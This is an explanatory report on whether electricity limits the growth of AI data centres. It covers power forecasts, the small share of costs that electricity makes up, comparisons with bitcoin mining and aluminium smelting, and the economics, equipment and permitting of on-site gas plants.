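# Whether cheap clean energy and a better grid could lift the power limit on AI

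## How electricity limits the growth of AI

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots and coding assistants run in data centres, which are large buildings full of computer chips. A big AI data centre draws as much electricity as a city at a single site, and its builder wants that electricity within a year or two. Power plants and high-voltage lines usually take longer to build, so many engineers, investors and officials see electricity as a limit on how fast AI can grow. Proposals for lifting the limit include connecting data centres to the grid faster, having them draw less power when the grid is most strained, and building solar farms with batteries, geothermal wells and nuclear reactors. How much any of these could help depends on what kind of limit electricity is.

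### From the power plant to the chip

Electricity reaches a data centre's chips through a chain of equipment, and each piece can carry only a limited amount of power. A transformer beside the power plant raises the voltage to hundreds of thousands of volts. The same power needs less current at a higher voltage, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so doubling the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter. The transmission line carries the electricity to a substation, where other transformers lower the voltage. Inside the data centre, it passes through equipment that bridges short interruptions and then reaches the racks of servers. Converters in the servers lower the voltage to roughly one volt for the chips. A new plant cannot supply a data centre if the line between them is full, and even a finished data centre cannot run while its transformer is on order.

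Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, about what a large nuclear reactor supplies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, says that is enough for around a million US homes. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy supplied by one million watts in one hour. One gigawatt supplied for a year comes to 8.76 million MWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Engineers size lines and transformers for the highest power a customer may draw, while the fuel a plant burns depends on how much energy it supplies.

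Less than half of the electricity that enters an AI data centre reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI calculated the proportions at full load, mostly from the published designs of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. For every watt the chips draw, the complete servers draw 1.53 watts. Switches and other equipment between the servers add 14% to that, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise the total by another 40%, to 2.44 watts. A site that takes 1 GW from the grid has about 710 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which is the power drawn by servers and networking equipment, and about 410 MW of that goes into the chips. Published figures for the "size" of a data centre may refer to the whole facility or to IT power, and the whole-facility figure is 40% larger.

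Data centres also want firm power, meaning power they can count on at any hour, including the hours of highest demand. Their owners have spent too much on chips to leave them idle on a windless night. Most sites keep diesel generators for emergencies, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. On a constrained grid, according to interface's *From Chips to Grids*, an AI cluster of 100 to 300 MW behaves more like an electricity-hungry factory than like ordinary IT. In one respect it is harder to supply than a factory, because its load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. That figure comes from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, part of the 2026 research on AI by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

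### How much power AI uses, and how much it may need

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold by the main manufacturers up to the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. For comparison, demand peaks at around 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, added the results, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building. The estimate is therefore a capacity, the power needed if all the chips ran at full power at once. Actual consumption is lower. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses IEA figures to put consumption by AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh for 2025, an average of just under 18 GW. The gap arises partly because the stock of chips grew during the year, partly because chips seldom run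 at their rated maximum, and partly because some AI chips are in data centres that the IEA does not count as AI-focused.

Individual AI data centres have grown faster than the electricity industry is used to. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest one, by IT power, has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW. By June 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, held it with about 950 MW. Epoch AI expected an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to pass 1 GW in October 2026, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the largest on its list for 2028, to reach 2.26 GW in May 2028. Those plans imply a doubling about every 18 months, much slower than the record so far. The slowdown could be an early sign of the power limit, or it could just mean that some of the record-holders of 2028 are not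 yet on the list.

Forecasts of how much electricity data centres will use in 2030 differ widely. The IEA expects consumption by all data centres worldwide to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh, about 3% of global electricity demand, with consumption by AI-focused centres tripling. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, forecasts 649 TWh for the United States alone. *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (Zheng, 2026) reports a forecast of 774 TWh for China by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Together, the two national forecasts are one and a half times the IEA's forecast for the whole world, so they cannot all be right.

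| Forecast for 2030 | Coverage | Figure | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World, all data centres | 950 TWh | 108 GW |
| Our World in Data, from the IEA | World, AI-focused | 465 TWh | 53 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | US, all data centres | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 74 GW (59–96) |
| Zheng, from Wood Mackenzie | China, all data centres | 774 TWh | 88 GW |

Much of the disagreement is about chips. Smith and colleagues start from forecasts of how many servers and AI chips the industry will ship, then multiply by the power each draws. Those forecasts are uncertain. Between one edition and the next, the number of AI chips expected in 2030 fell by as much as half, though the newer chips are individually more powerful. Lacking better data, the Berkeley study also assigns all the world's custom-made AI chips to the United States, which raises the American figure. Most importantly, it doesn't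 consider whether the grid could supply the electricity, so its figure is closer to what the industry would use if power were no obstacle. The IEA accounts for shortages and judges that they have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

Forecasts of capacity are higher than forecasts of average power use. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use only about half of the grid connection they request, because of spare equipment and maintenance, so 74 GW of average use requires 148 GW of connections. In one of their scenarios, AI servers are used more heavily and draw more power when idle, which raises energy use in 2030 by a fifth without requiring any more connection capacity. For AI alone, Epoch AI thought in 2025 that more than 50 GW of US capacity was plausible by 2030. By July 2026, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also for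 Epoch AI, that US demand could reach 100 GW if the trend continued.

Developers' announcements are a poor guide to how much power data centers will use. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and that half of those built will reach their planned power. It concludes that data centers will use a quarter of the planned power. This is probably somewhat low, since a site that misses its target still uses some power, but even a corrected estimate would be far below the planned total.

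### Why better chips have not reduced demand

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. This would cut electricity use by nearly 30% a year if the amount of computation stayed fixed, but the computation used in the largest training runs, in which models learn from data, has grown four- to fivefold a year. The length of these runs has also grown by 26% to 50% a year. A longer run spreads the same work over more days, so it needs less power at any moment. In 2025, Epoch AI and the American electricity research institute EPRI broke down the yearly growth in the power these runs need as the growth in computation, divided by the growth in efficiency and by the growth in run length. With middling values, 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.38) gives about 2.3, close to the 2.2-fold yearly growth in power that Epoch AI had observed.

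Training runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate, because many already last over 100 days and developers want to move on to the next model. Epoch AI therefore expected power needs to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, so that the largest single run would need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. It did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

Epoch AI finds that the record-breaking sites have doubled their computing capacity every seven months and their power every ten months. Over a year, computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 and power by a factor of 2.3, so computing capacity per watt rises by the same 40%.

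Something similar happens once models are in use. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But people have moved to tasks that use more energy. Our World in Data gives about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query and around 50 for a request to an AI agent that reasons through several steps, more than 150 times as much. Cheaper computation probably causes some of this shift, by making it worthwhile to run tasks that were once too expensive.

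Efficiency still matters where power is short, because it lets the same power connection support more computation. If the power supply stopped growing, operators could keep expanding computing capacity by up to about 40% a year as they replaced old chips with new ones. That would be a severe slowdown for an industry used to quadrupling the computation in its largest training runs every year.

### The scarcest input

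Electricity is one of several things that an AI data centre needs, and an abundance of one does not make up for a lack of another. As a formula:

$$C = \min(C_{\text{power}},\ C_{\text{chips}},\ C_{\text{money}},\ C_{\text{buildings}})$$

*C* is the computing power that a company can install in some period. Each term on the right is the amount that one input would allow if the others were unlimited. Suppose a company has firm power for 500,000 chips, money for 400,000 and buildings for 350,000, but its supplier will deliver only 300,000. The company can then install 300,000 chips, and doubling its power would not raise that number. If the supplier delivered 100,000 more chips, the company could install only 50,000 of them before it ran out of buildings. The input in shortest supply is called the binding constraint, and adding more of it increases *C* only until another input becomes the limit.

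Real inputs are less rigid than this. A company can spend money to get power sooner, for instance by burning gas on its own site, and it can buy more efficient chips to get more computing from the connection it has. If chip factories have no spare output, a new gigawatt in Texas raises one company's *C* but not the world's, because the chips that company installs would otherwise have gone to another. This is plausible, since the IEA reports simultaneous shortages of grid connections, chips, memory and capital.

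"Power is the constraint" can mean that electricity costs too much, that there is too little of it, or that it arrives too late. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, came close to naming all three in the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, when he spoke of "secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity". A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. Cheaper solar panels, for example, do not shorten the wait for a transformer. A reactor that opens in 2036 adds to the supply, but too late for a company that has to train its next model in 2027.

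The price of electricity looks like the weakest of the three limits. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs little compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power too.

Whether there is too little electricity for AI depends on the place. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that the world's electricity demand will rise 3.6% in 2026. That is roughly 1,000 TWh, about twice what the agency expects data centres to add in five years. The world as a whole can evidently build power supply on the scale that AI needs. But data centres cluster, and they already use more than a fifth of the electricity in Ireland and over a quarter in Virginia. National grids also differ in size. In a comparison by Epoch AI, 30 GW was about 5% of average generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 50% in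 France and 90% in the United Kingdom.

American developers complain most often about delay. The industry calls the wait between requesting electricity at a site and receiving it "time to power". A large AI data centre takes around two years to build, and SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built its first Colossus in 122 days. When a grid connection takes several years, it determines when the chips can start running, regardless of how much electricity the country generates or what that electricity costs.

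### Who gets the computing power

A limit on total computing power may also affect how AI is shared out. AI is concentrated when a few companies or countries hold most of the computing power, or most of the ability to build leading models. Computing power is already highly concentrated. All the sites on Epoch AI's list of past and expected record-holders up to May 2028 are in the United States and belong to five companies: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI. The first four are hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centres. The ability to build leading models can be distributed differently, because owners rent out their machines. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the limit of current ability), owns none of these sites but uses several of them.

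Every proposal for more or better electricity should be judged on whether it would make AI grow faster and whether it would spread AI among more companies and countries. It could do the first without the second. If Amazon and a small start-up are both waiting for a grid connection and the wait disappears, each can install only as much computing capacity as its next-scarcest input allows, which may be very little for the start-up.

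## How much cheaper electricity would lower the cost of AI

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data centre costs, so cheaper electricity would make AI only slightly cheaper. In a 2026 model by Epoch AI, a typical American data centre with 1 GW of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, and free electricity would cut that by about 7%. A hyperscaler owns and runs the modelled data centre, which uses only Nvidia GB200 NVL72 servers.

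### Turning purchase prices into yearly costs

An operator pays for servers once and for electricity every month. To compare the two, Epoch AI multiplies each purchase price by a capital recovery factor. The factor is the yearly payment, per dollar borrowed, on a loan that repays the price with interest over the life of the equipment:

$$\text{CRF} = \frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

Here *r* is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect, and *n* is the asset's life in years. With a return of 9% and a life of five and a half years, for example, the factor is 0.24, so $1 million of servers costs about $240,000 a year. Dividing the price by the lifetime would give $182,000, and the difference is the investors' return. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. Land doesn't wear out, so the model's cost for it is only what the money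 could have earned elsewhere.

Servers account for 60% of the yearly cost, or about $5.1 billion, and electricity for 7%, according to *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*, a commentary on the model by the analyst firm theCUBE Research. The remaining third goes to networking, the building, substations, fibre cables, maintenance, staff, taxes, land and water.

A separate Epoch AI estimate of construction costs, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, gives a rough check. IT hardware accounts for $30 billion of that and everything else for $14 billion. Multiplying these amounts by the two factors gives annual costs of $7.2 billion and $1.8 billion. Electricity brings the annual total to $9.6 billion, somewhat above the model's figure. Electricity is 6% of the total.

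### The electricity bill

The yearly bill is a single multiplication:

$$1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 1.14 \times 0.71 \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} \times \$0.0834 \approx \$590\ \text{million}$$

A data centre with 1 GW of IT equipment uses about 7.1 TWh of electricity a year. Its servers draw 71% of their rated power on average, and cooling and electrical losses add 14% to that. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $590 million a year.

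The 14% overhead comes from an estimate of the energy that AI data centres use. Epoch AI gives a higher figure of 40% for a data centre at full load, and that figure is suitable for sizing a grid connection. Using 40% here would raise the bill to about $730 million, still under 9% of the total.

The table shows what happens to the model when one input changes.

| Case | Electricity, per year | All costs, per year | Electricity's share |
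|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Electricity at half price | $0.30 billion | $8.2 billion | 3.6% |
| Free electricity | 0 | $7.9 billion | 0 |
| IT equipment lasts three years | $0.59 billion | $13 billion | 4.5% |
| IT equipment lasts seven years | $0.59 billion | $7 billion | 8.4% |

A company with a fixed budget could therefore buy under 4% more computing if electricity were half the price, and 7.5% more if it were free. A 12% discount on servers would save as much as free electricity. Chip performance per dollar rises 37% a year, according to an Epoch AI figure reported by Tech Jacks Solutions. If whole servers improve at the same pace, free electricity is worth about five months of progress. The lifespan of the servers matters far more than the price of power, since shortening it from seven years to three adds $6 billion a year, ten times the electricity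 bill.

A different calculation gives a similar answer. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates the cost of building a 400 MW data centre and running it for three years. In the United States, servers cost $5.6 billion, construction costs $4 billion, and electricity costs just under $600 million, or between 5% and 6% of the total. In China, the electricity would cost about $350 million. That saving of nearly $250 million is substantial, but much smaller than the $1.6 billion saved through cheaper Chinese construction.

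### Where the model could mislead

The 8.34 cents is Epoch AI's average of 2024 industrial electricity prices by state, weighted by the number of data centre projects in each. Prices have since risen, and some buyers pay well above the average. AlCircle's *How is electricity reshaping the future of aluminium smelters* reports that technology companies are signing contracts above $115 per MWh, or 11.5 cents per kWh. At that price, the electricity bill would be about $815 million a year, or 9% of the total. Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, assumes 15 cents and a steady draw of a full gigawatt, which comes to $1.3 billion a year. That would still be 14% of the total if the other costs in Epoch AI's model stayed the same.

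Electricity prices vary more outside the United States. For medium-sized business customers in late 2025, theCUBE Research gives official prices of €74.8 per MWh in Finland and €255.2 in Ireland, the highest in the EU. At the Irish price, electricity for Epoch AI's data centre would cost about $2.1 billion a year, or 21% of its total costs. Moving to Finland would cut total costs by 15%, which is enough to influence where a company builds. However, the operator of a large data centre would negotiate a lower price than these, and companies have built data centres in Ireland despite its expensive electricity.

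The model also assumes that all the power comes from the grid. A data centre with its own power plant has to pay for the plant as well, and its energy may cost more or less than the grid's.

The choice of server also matters, because some chips use much more electricity for the same work. ChinaTalk compares Nvidia's GB200 with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, the best Chinese alternative when it made the estimate. A 400 MW site filled with Huawei's machines would deliver about half as much usable computing as one filled with Nvidia's. Electricity would cost the Chinese site about 40% less in total but slightly more per unit of computing, so China's cheap power roughly makes up for its less efficient chips.

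### Industries that move to cheap power

Bitcoin mining also fills large buildings with chips, but there the price of electricity determines which firms stay in business. Miners' computers compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winners receive new bitcoins. Every miner's bitcoins sell for the same price, so a firm can beat its rivals only by having lower costs. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining firms that together had nearly half of the network's computing power. The median firm paid $45 per MWh for electricity and $55.50 per MWh with other cash expenses included, so electricity made up 81% of cash running costs. Halving the price of electricity would cut those costs by about 41%.

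Cash running costs exclude the machines, so 81% is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 7%. One fairer comparison uses revenue. Miners spent $2.1 billion on energy in the third quarter of 2025, according to a J.P. Morgan estimate in Wang (2026), *Bitcoin miners spent an estimated $2.1 billion on energy in Q3 2025*. The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025) puts their revenue for the whole year at about $17.2 billion, so energy took roughly half of an average quarter's revenue. Another excludes the machines from AI's costs too. For a cluster of 24,576 Nvidia chips at Meta, theCUBE Research cites a model in which energy is about 9% of all costs over four years but 32% of cash running costs.

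Cryptocurrency mining and AI computing differ mainly in how much equipment they need per megawatt and how much that equipment earns. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance puts the investment at up to $1.2 million per megawatt for mining and $40 million for a company that sells AI computing. Each megawatt-hour brings in $80 to $151 in mining and $1,600 to $4,000 in AI. If electricity went up by $40 per MWh, a miner with older machines would lose money every hour it ran them, while the added cost to the AI company would be at most 2.5% of its revenue.

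So miners go where power is cheap. Some set up at oil fields and generate electricity from gas that drillers would otherwise burn off. Others set up next to wind and solar farms that produce more than the local grid can use. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of firms were highly concerned about long-term increases in energy prices, a larger share than were highly concerned about government action or the price of bitcoin.

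Aluminium smelters are even more tied to cheap power, because they cannot easily move once built. AlCircle says electricity makes up 30% to 50% of the cost of smelting and that smelters need power contracts of 10 to 20 years at around $40 per MWh. The industry's American trade group says a single smelter can use about 11 TWh a year. That is more than Epoch AI's 1 GW data centre. The United States had 25 working smelters in 2000 and has four now, according to S&P Global (2026), while Canada, with its cheap hydropower, has taken much of the business.

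Aluminium smelters are now losing the competition for electricity to data centres. Alcoa's chief financial officer, Molly Beerman, told investors that the aluminium producer looks for power at $30 to $40 per MWh, while data centres pay more than $100. In Kentucky, Century Aluminum shut its Hawesville smelter in 2022 when energy prices jumped. It planned to reopen within a year, but prices stayed high. Andy Home's Reuters column *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts* (2026) reports that Century sold the site to TeraWulf, a data centre developer, even though a 50% import tariff had pushed American aluminium prices far above the world price. TeraWulf wanted a site with a power contract and electrical equipment already in place, according to E&E News' *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access*.

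The AI industry can pay more than twice as much for electricity as smelters can, so it doesn't need cheap electricity to grow. Lower prices might keep the remaining smelters open, but they would change few decisions about AI data centres, except the choice between places where prices differ as much as they do between Finland and Ireland.

### Will the cost of AI approach the cost of energy?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects electricity to matter much more in the long run. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that if the production of data centres becomes automated, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He had made the same argument to the US Senate in May 2025. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing, Altman said that robots will make chips and networking equipment cheaper and cheaper, whereas "an electron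 is an electron".

This is a forecast about a world with robot factories, so today's 7% doesn't refute it. But the model does show how much would have to change. The cost of a computation has two parts:

$$c = h + p \times e$$

The cost of a computation is *h* + *p* × *e*, where *p* is the price of electricity, *e* is the energy the computation uses, and *h* is the cost of everything else, including hardware and buildings. At present *h* is about 13 times *p* × *e*. For electricity to make up even half of the cost, *h* would have to fall thirteenfold while *p* × *e* stayed the same.

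The electricity cost of AI has so far fallen at nearly the same rate as the hardware cost. The 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency that Epoch AI finds almost matches the 37% gain in performance per dollar, so electricity's share of the total is barely changing. Rapid falls in the price of AI don't show that its cost is converging on the cost of electricity either. Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) puts the drop in the cost of using a given level of AI at about tenfold a year, but better software and smaller models save hardware and electricity together. If energy efficiency stopped improving and the hardware cost *h* kept falling at the rate of chip prices, electricity would reach half of the total in about eight years, and the cost of AI would be moving toward the cost of electricity, as Altman predicted.

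Cheap chips alone would not be enough. The building, cooling and electrical equipment have to be sized for the power the chips draw, whatever the chips cost. On Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt, this infrastructure costs about $1.8 billion a year, three times the electricity bill. Even if the servers were free, electricity would be only a quarter of the remaining cost. Robots would also have to make construction much cheaper, which is presumably why Altman speaks of automating whole data centres.

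Suppose the price of everything in the data centre fell by 90%, so that the IT hardware cost $3 billion and the rest $1.4 billion, and the servers lasted ten years. At a 9% return, the hardware would then cost about $470 million a year and the rest $180 million. Electricity, still $590 million a year, would make up 48% of the total, excluding staff, taxes and maintenance. So cutting prices tenfold and nearly doubling chip lifetimes would get about halfway to Altman's prediction.

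Some of that fall could come from lower supplier profits rather than from robots. Rasgon estimates that the factory that makes the main AI chips receives only 2.5% to 3% of what a data centre costs to build. Much of the rest pays for memory, other parts and the margins of companies in the supply chain. He calculates that if chip designers kept a margin of around 50%, the same capital would buy nearly 19% more racks, which makes each rack about 16% cheaper. The same price cut on the servers in Epoch AI's model would save about $800 million a year, more than free electricity would.

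Longer chip lifetimes are harder to count on. A chip is worth keeping for ten years only if newer chips are not much better. At the current rate of improvement, a chip ten years newer would do nearly 30 times as much work with the same electricity, so an operator short of power would replace the old one long before it wore out.

The price of electricity could also fall. Solar panels, turbines and power lines are manufactured goods, and robots that could build chip factories could presumably build those too. Altman himself expects energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. If that halved the price of electricity, all other costs would have to fall by a further half for electricity to make up the same share of the total.

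Altman also told the senators that the abundance of AI "will be limited by the abundance of energy". This claim is about the quantity of AI, so it could be true even if electricity never exceeds 7% of the cost.

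## What waiting for power costs, and why builders burn gas on site

A data centre earns nothing until it has electricity, so a company that would hardly notice a few extra cents per kilowatt-hour will pay billions of dollars to start a year earlier. Many companies now start sooner by building gas-fired power plants beside their data centres, although this electricity usually costs more and pollutes more than the grid's.

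### The value of an earlier start

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, put the cost of an on-site plant at about $5 billion for a data centre with 1 GW of IT power. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research to investors. Whether the plant is worth building depends on how much sooner it lets the data centre open:

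$$t = \frac{K}{V}$$

Here *K* is the cost of the plant, *V* is the data centre's annual net income, and *t* is the head start, in years, that pays for the plant. If *K* is $5 billion and *V* is $10 billion, *t* is six months. If *V* is $100 billion, *t* is 18 days.

Both values of *V* follow SemiAnalysis estimates of revenue. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) estimated that a company renting out AI computing takes in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Nine months later, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90%. That can hold only for the busiest machines of the most successful developers. If all the roughly 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025 earned as much, AI would bring in $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of the American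 economy. An independent range from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, $1,600 to $4,000 in revenue per MWh, is nearer the lower estimate, at $14 billion to $35 billion for a gigawatt supplied all year.

How much of that revenue a delay costs depends on whether the company has already bought its chips. If it has, it pays for them whether or not they are running, so a month's delay costs it nearly a month's revenue. If it can postpone the purchase, it loses only the profit. Epoch AI's model data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, so annual revenue of $10 billion to $12 billion would leave a profit of $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The gas plant would then have to bring the opening forward by 17 to 40 months to cover its cost. It could still be worthwhile, since a grid connection can take four to seven years, according to the economist Meredith Fowlie (2026) in *Buying Time, Burning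 Gas*.

The price of on-site electricity leads to a similar break-even. Fowlie cites a ten-year contract, reportedly priced at $140 to $160 per MWh, under which the pipeline company Williams is building two 200 MW gas plants for Meta in Ohio. At $150, electricity for Epoch AI's data centre would cost about $470 million a year more than at the average grid price, adding less than 6% to the data centre's total costs. Over ten years the premium would come to $4.7 billion, close to the price of the plant.

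Speed is worth more to these companies than to everyone else, so when they race each other, they will spend more on it than it is worth to society. Fowlie argues that if Meta gets six months ahead of its rivals, much of its gain is market share and profit that the rivals would otherwise have had, while the public gets the technology only slightly sooner.

### Whether money can solve the problem

If buyers will pay this much, someone should be willing to sell them power. In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 newsletter, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky gives reasons for the same view in the institute's later guide. American electricity generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, and the inflation-adjusted price has barely changed since the early 2000s.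 Flat output doesn't show that the country can't build more. Now that demand is rising, AI companies can pay for gas turbines, solar farms and batteries, or agree to use less power when the grid is most strained.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026), a former official in the British government's energy department, explains why money might not ease it. Horton writes that high-voltage transformers have recently taken five years or more to arrive, and that large gas turbines commonly take over five years. Waits for portable turbines are also growing as more data centres order them. Horton cites a Bloomberg count in which only a third of the 12 GW of data centre campuses planned for 2026 were under construction.

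Manufacturers could build more factories, but the previous boom gave them reason to wait for proof that demand from AI will last. American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then demand for new equipment collapsed. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed plants and cut a tenth of its transformer staff.

Part of this disagreement is about dates. Ostrovsky says the United States can "probably" supply perhaps 100 GW for AI by 2030. Horton is more worried about the hundreds of gigawatts that the same trend would require by the mid-2030s. But Horton also argues that private networks of solar panels and batteries won't work for gigawatt-scale data centres today, because they need made-to-order transformers. Private gas networks need such equipment too, and companies are building them at that scale. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues reported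 that OpenAI was about to start running a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT power and no grid connection.

Epoch AI's argument is strongest for a single rich buyer, who can outbid others for scarce equipment. Customers already resell their places in turbine makers' order books. Holbrook and colleagues found one place that sold for 16% above the factory price, or 46% above it with all costs included. That premium is trivial compared with a year of lost revenue. But a resale only moves a turbine from one customer to another. Total supply grows when factories expand, which takes years.

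### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

On-site generation is often called behind-the-meter power, after the meter that measures the electricity passing between a customer and the grid. Some sites have no grid connection, and others have a small one. A 1,000 MW data centre might have 1,200 MW of generators and permission to import 250 MW from the grid. If all its generators failed, it would have to cut its demand by 750 MW or find that power elsewhere on the site. Many builders plan to run the data centre on their generators until the grid connection is ready, then keep the generators as backup.

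Utilities prefer large combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. These turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. They also take about two years to assemble, after a wait for the main turbine that now runs into the 2030s. Data centre builders have turned to smaller machines that waste more fuel but fit on trucks or arrive in pieces. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures at the end of 2025:

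| Equipment | Output per unit | Cost per kW | Wait for delivery | Cold start to full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial gas turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | About 20 minutes |
| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | About 10 minutes |

The waits for turbines have since lengthened. By September 2026 turbine makers were sold out through 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and orders had shifted to piston engines, which work like much larger car engines. Utilities buy few of these engines, and making them takes less of the heat-resistant alloys that limit turbine production. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level.

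Fuel cells also run on natural gas, but they turn it into electricity without burning it, through a chemical reaction. They still emit carbon dioxide, but far less nitrogen oxides than turbines and engines do. Bloom Energy has nearly all of the fuel cell orders.

At $2,000 per kilowatt, a gigawatt of engines costs $2 billion, much less than the $5 billion SemiAnalysis gives for a whole plant. Extra capacity probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's Texas campus has over five hundred engines of 4.25 MW each, or more than 2.1 GW of generators for 1.4 GW of IT power. The surplus covers cooling, electrical losses and engines out of service. At the same ratio, the engines for 1 GW of IT power would cost about $3 billion. Batteries, transformers, switchgear and price rises since 2025 could account for the rest.

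### From an order to a working plant

Holbrook and colleagues describe six obstacles to building an on-site plant, including buying the generators. Financing is usually the first. A developer could once reserve a grid connection for a few million dollars and then look for a tenant, but with an on-site plant it needs billions before it has anything to sell. Lenders want a long contract with a reliable customer, while the customer wants a believable opening date, which the developer can't give until it has paid deposits on equipment. xAI avoided this problem by building for its own use, probably with shareholders' money. Others hire specialists such as VoltaGrid, which own the generators and sell guaranteed power.

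The air permit can take a year or more, even in fast states. American regulators start from a plant's potential to emit, meaning the tons of each pollutant it would release by running flat out all year. Above 250 tons, a plant of simple gas turbines needs a full federal review, with modelling of its effect on the air and the best available pollution controls. For nitrogen oxides, the potential to emit is the plant's output multiplied by the hours in a year and the emissions per kilowatt-hour:

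$$250{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} \times 0.10\ \text{g/kWh} = 219\ \text{tonnes} \approx 241\ \text{US tons}$$

Even with good controls, a plant reaches the limit at about 259 MW, a quarter of what a large AI campus needs. The limit is lower where the air already fails federal standards. In Dallas and Houston it is 25 tons, which a plant with the same equipment would reach at 26 MW.

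Developers have tried to stay under the emissions limit by splitting plants up or promising to run them less. At Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, the developer applied for two separate gas plants in November 2025. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer offered to cap it at 248.9. State officials decided they could not enforce a cap so close to the limit. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, but after 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, it withdrew the applications in April 2026. It then redesigned the project around fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's supreme court paused the permit proceedings, so the delay continued.

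Project Jupiter also lacks gas. Its pipeline was due on 15 August 2026, but regulators had not approved a route by then. The pipeline company now aims for February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect April or May. A nearby pipeline doesn't guarantee fuel, since other customers may have reserved all its capacity. One Texas campus has applied for permission to run 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW.

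A plant then needs transformers and switchgear, which the data centre also needs, and people to install them. Holbrook and colleagues forecast that American data centre construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. The type of generator determines which scarce workers a plant needs. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, of whom the United States has 10,200. Piston engines don't, but they need electricians, who are also needed to build the data centre. Engines also need regular maintenance, and a typical one running 8,000 hours a year needs the upper part of its cylinders overhauled every two and a half years.

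Finally, the plant has to run without support from a grid. The load jumps whenever the thousands of chips training a model start or pause together. On a large grid, the spinning mass of hundreds of generators absorbs such jumps. At xAI's first Colossus, the load swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and swings like these wear out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load. The plant also has to supply enough current during a short circuit to trip the breakers. Turbines and engines can briefly supply five to ten times their normal current. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells supply at most about twice theirs, so a site that relies on them needs extra machines to make its breakers trip reliably.

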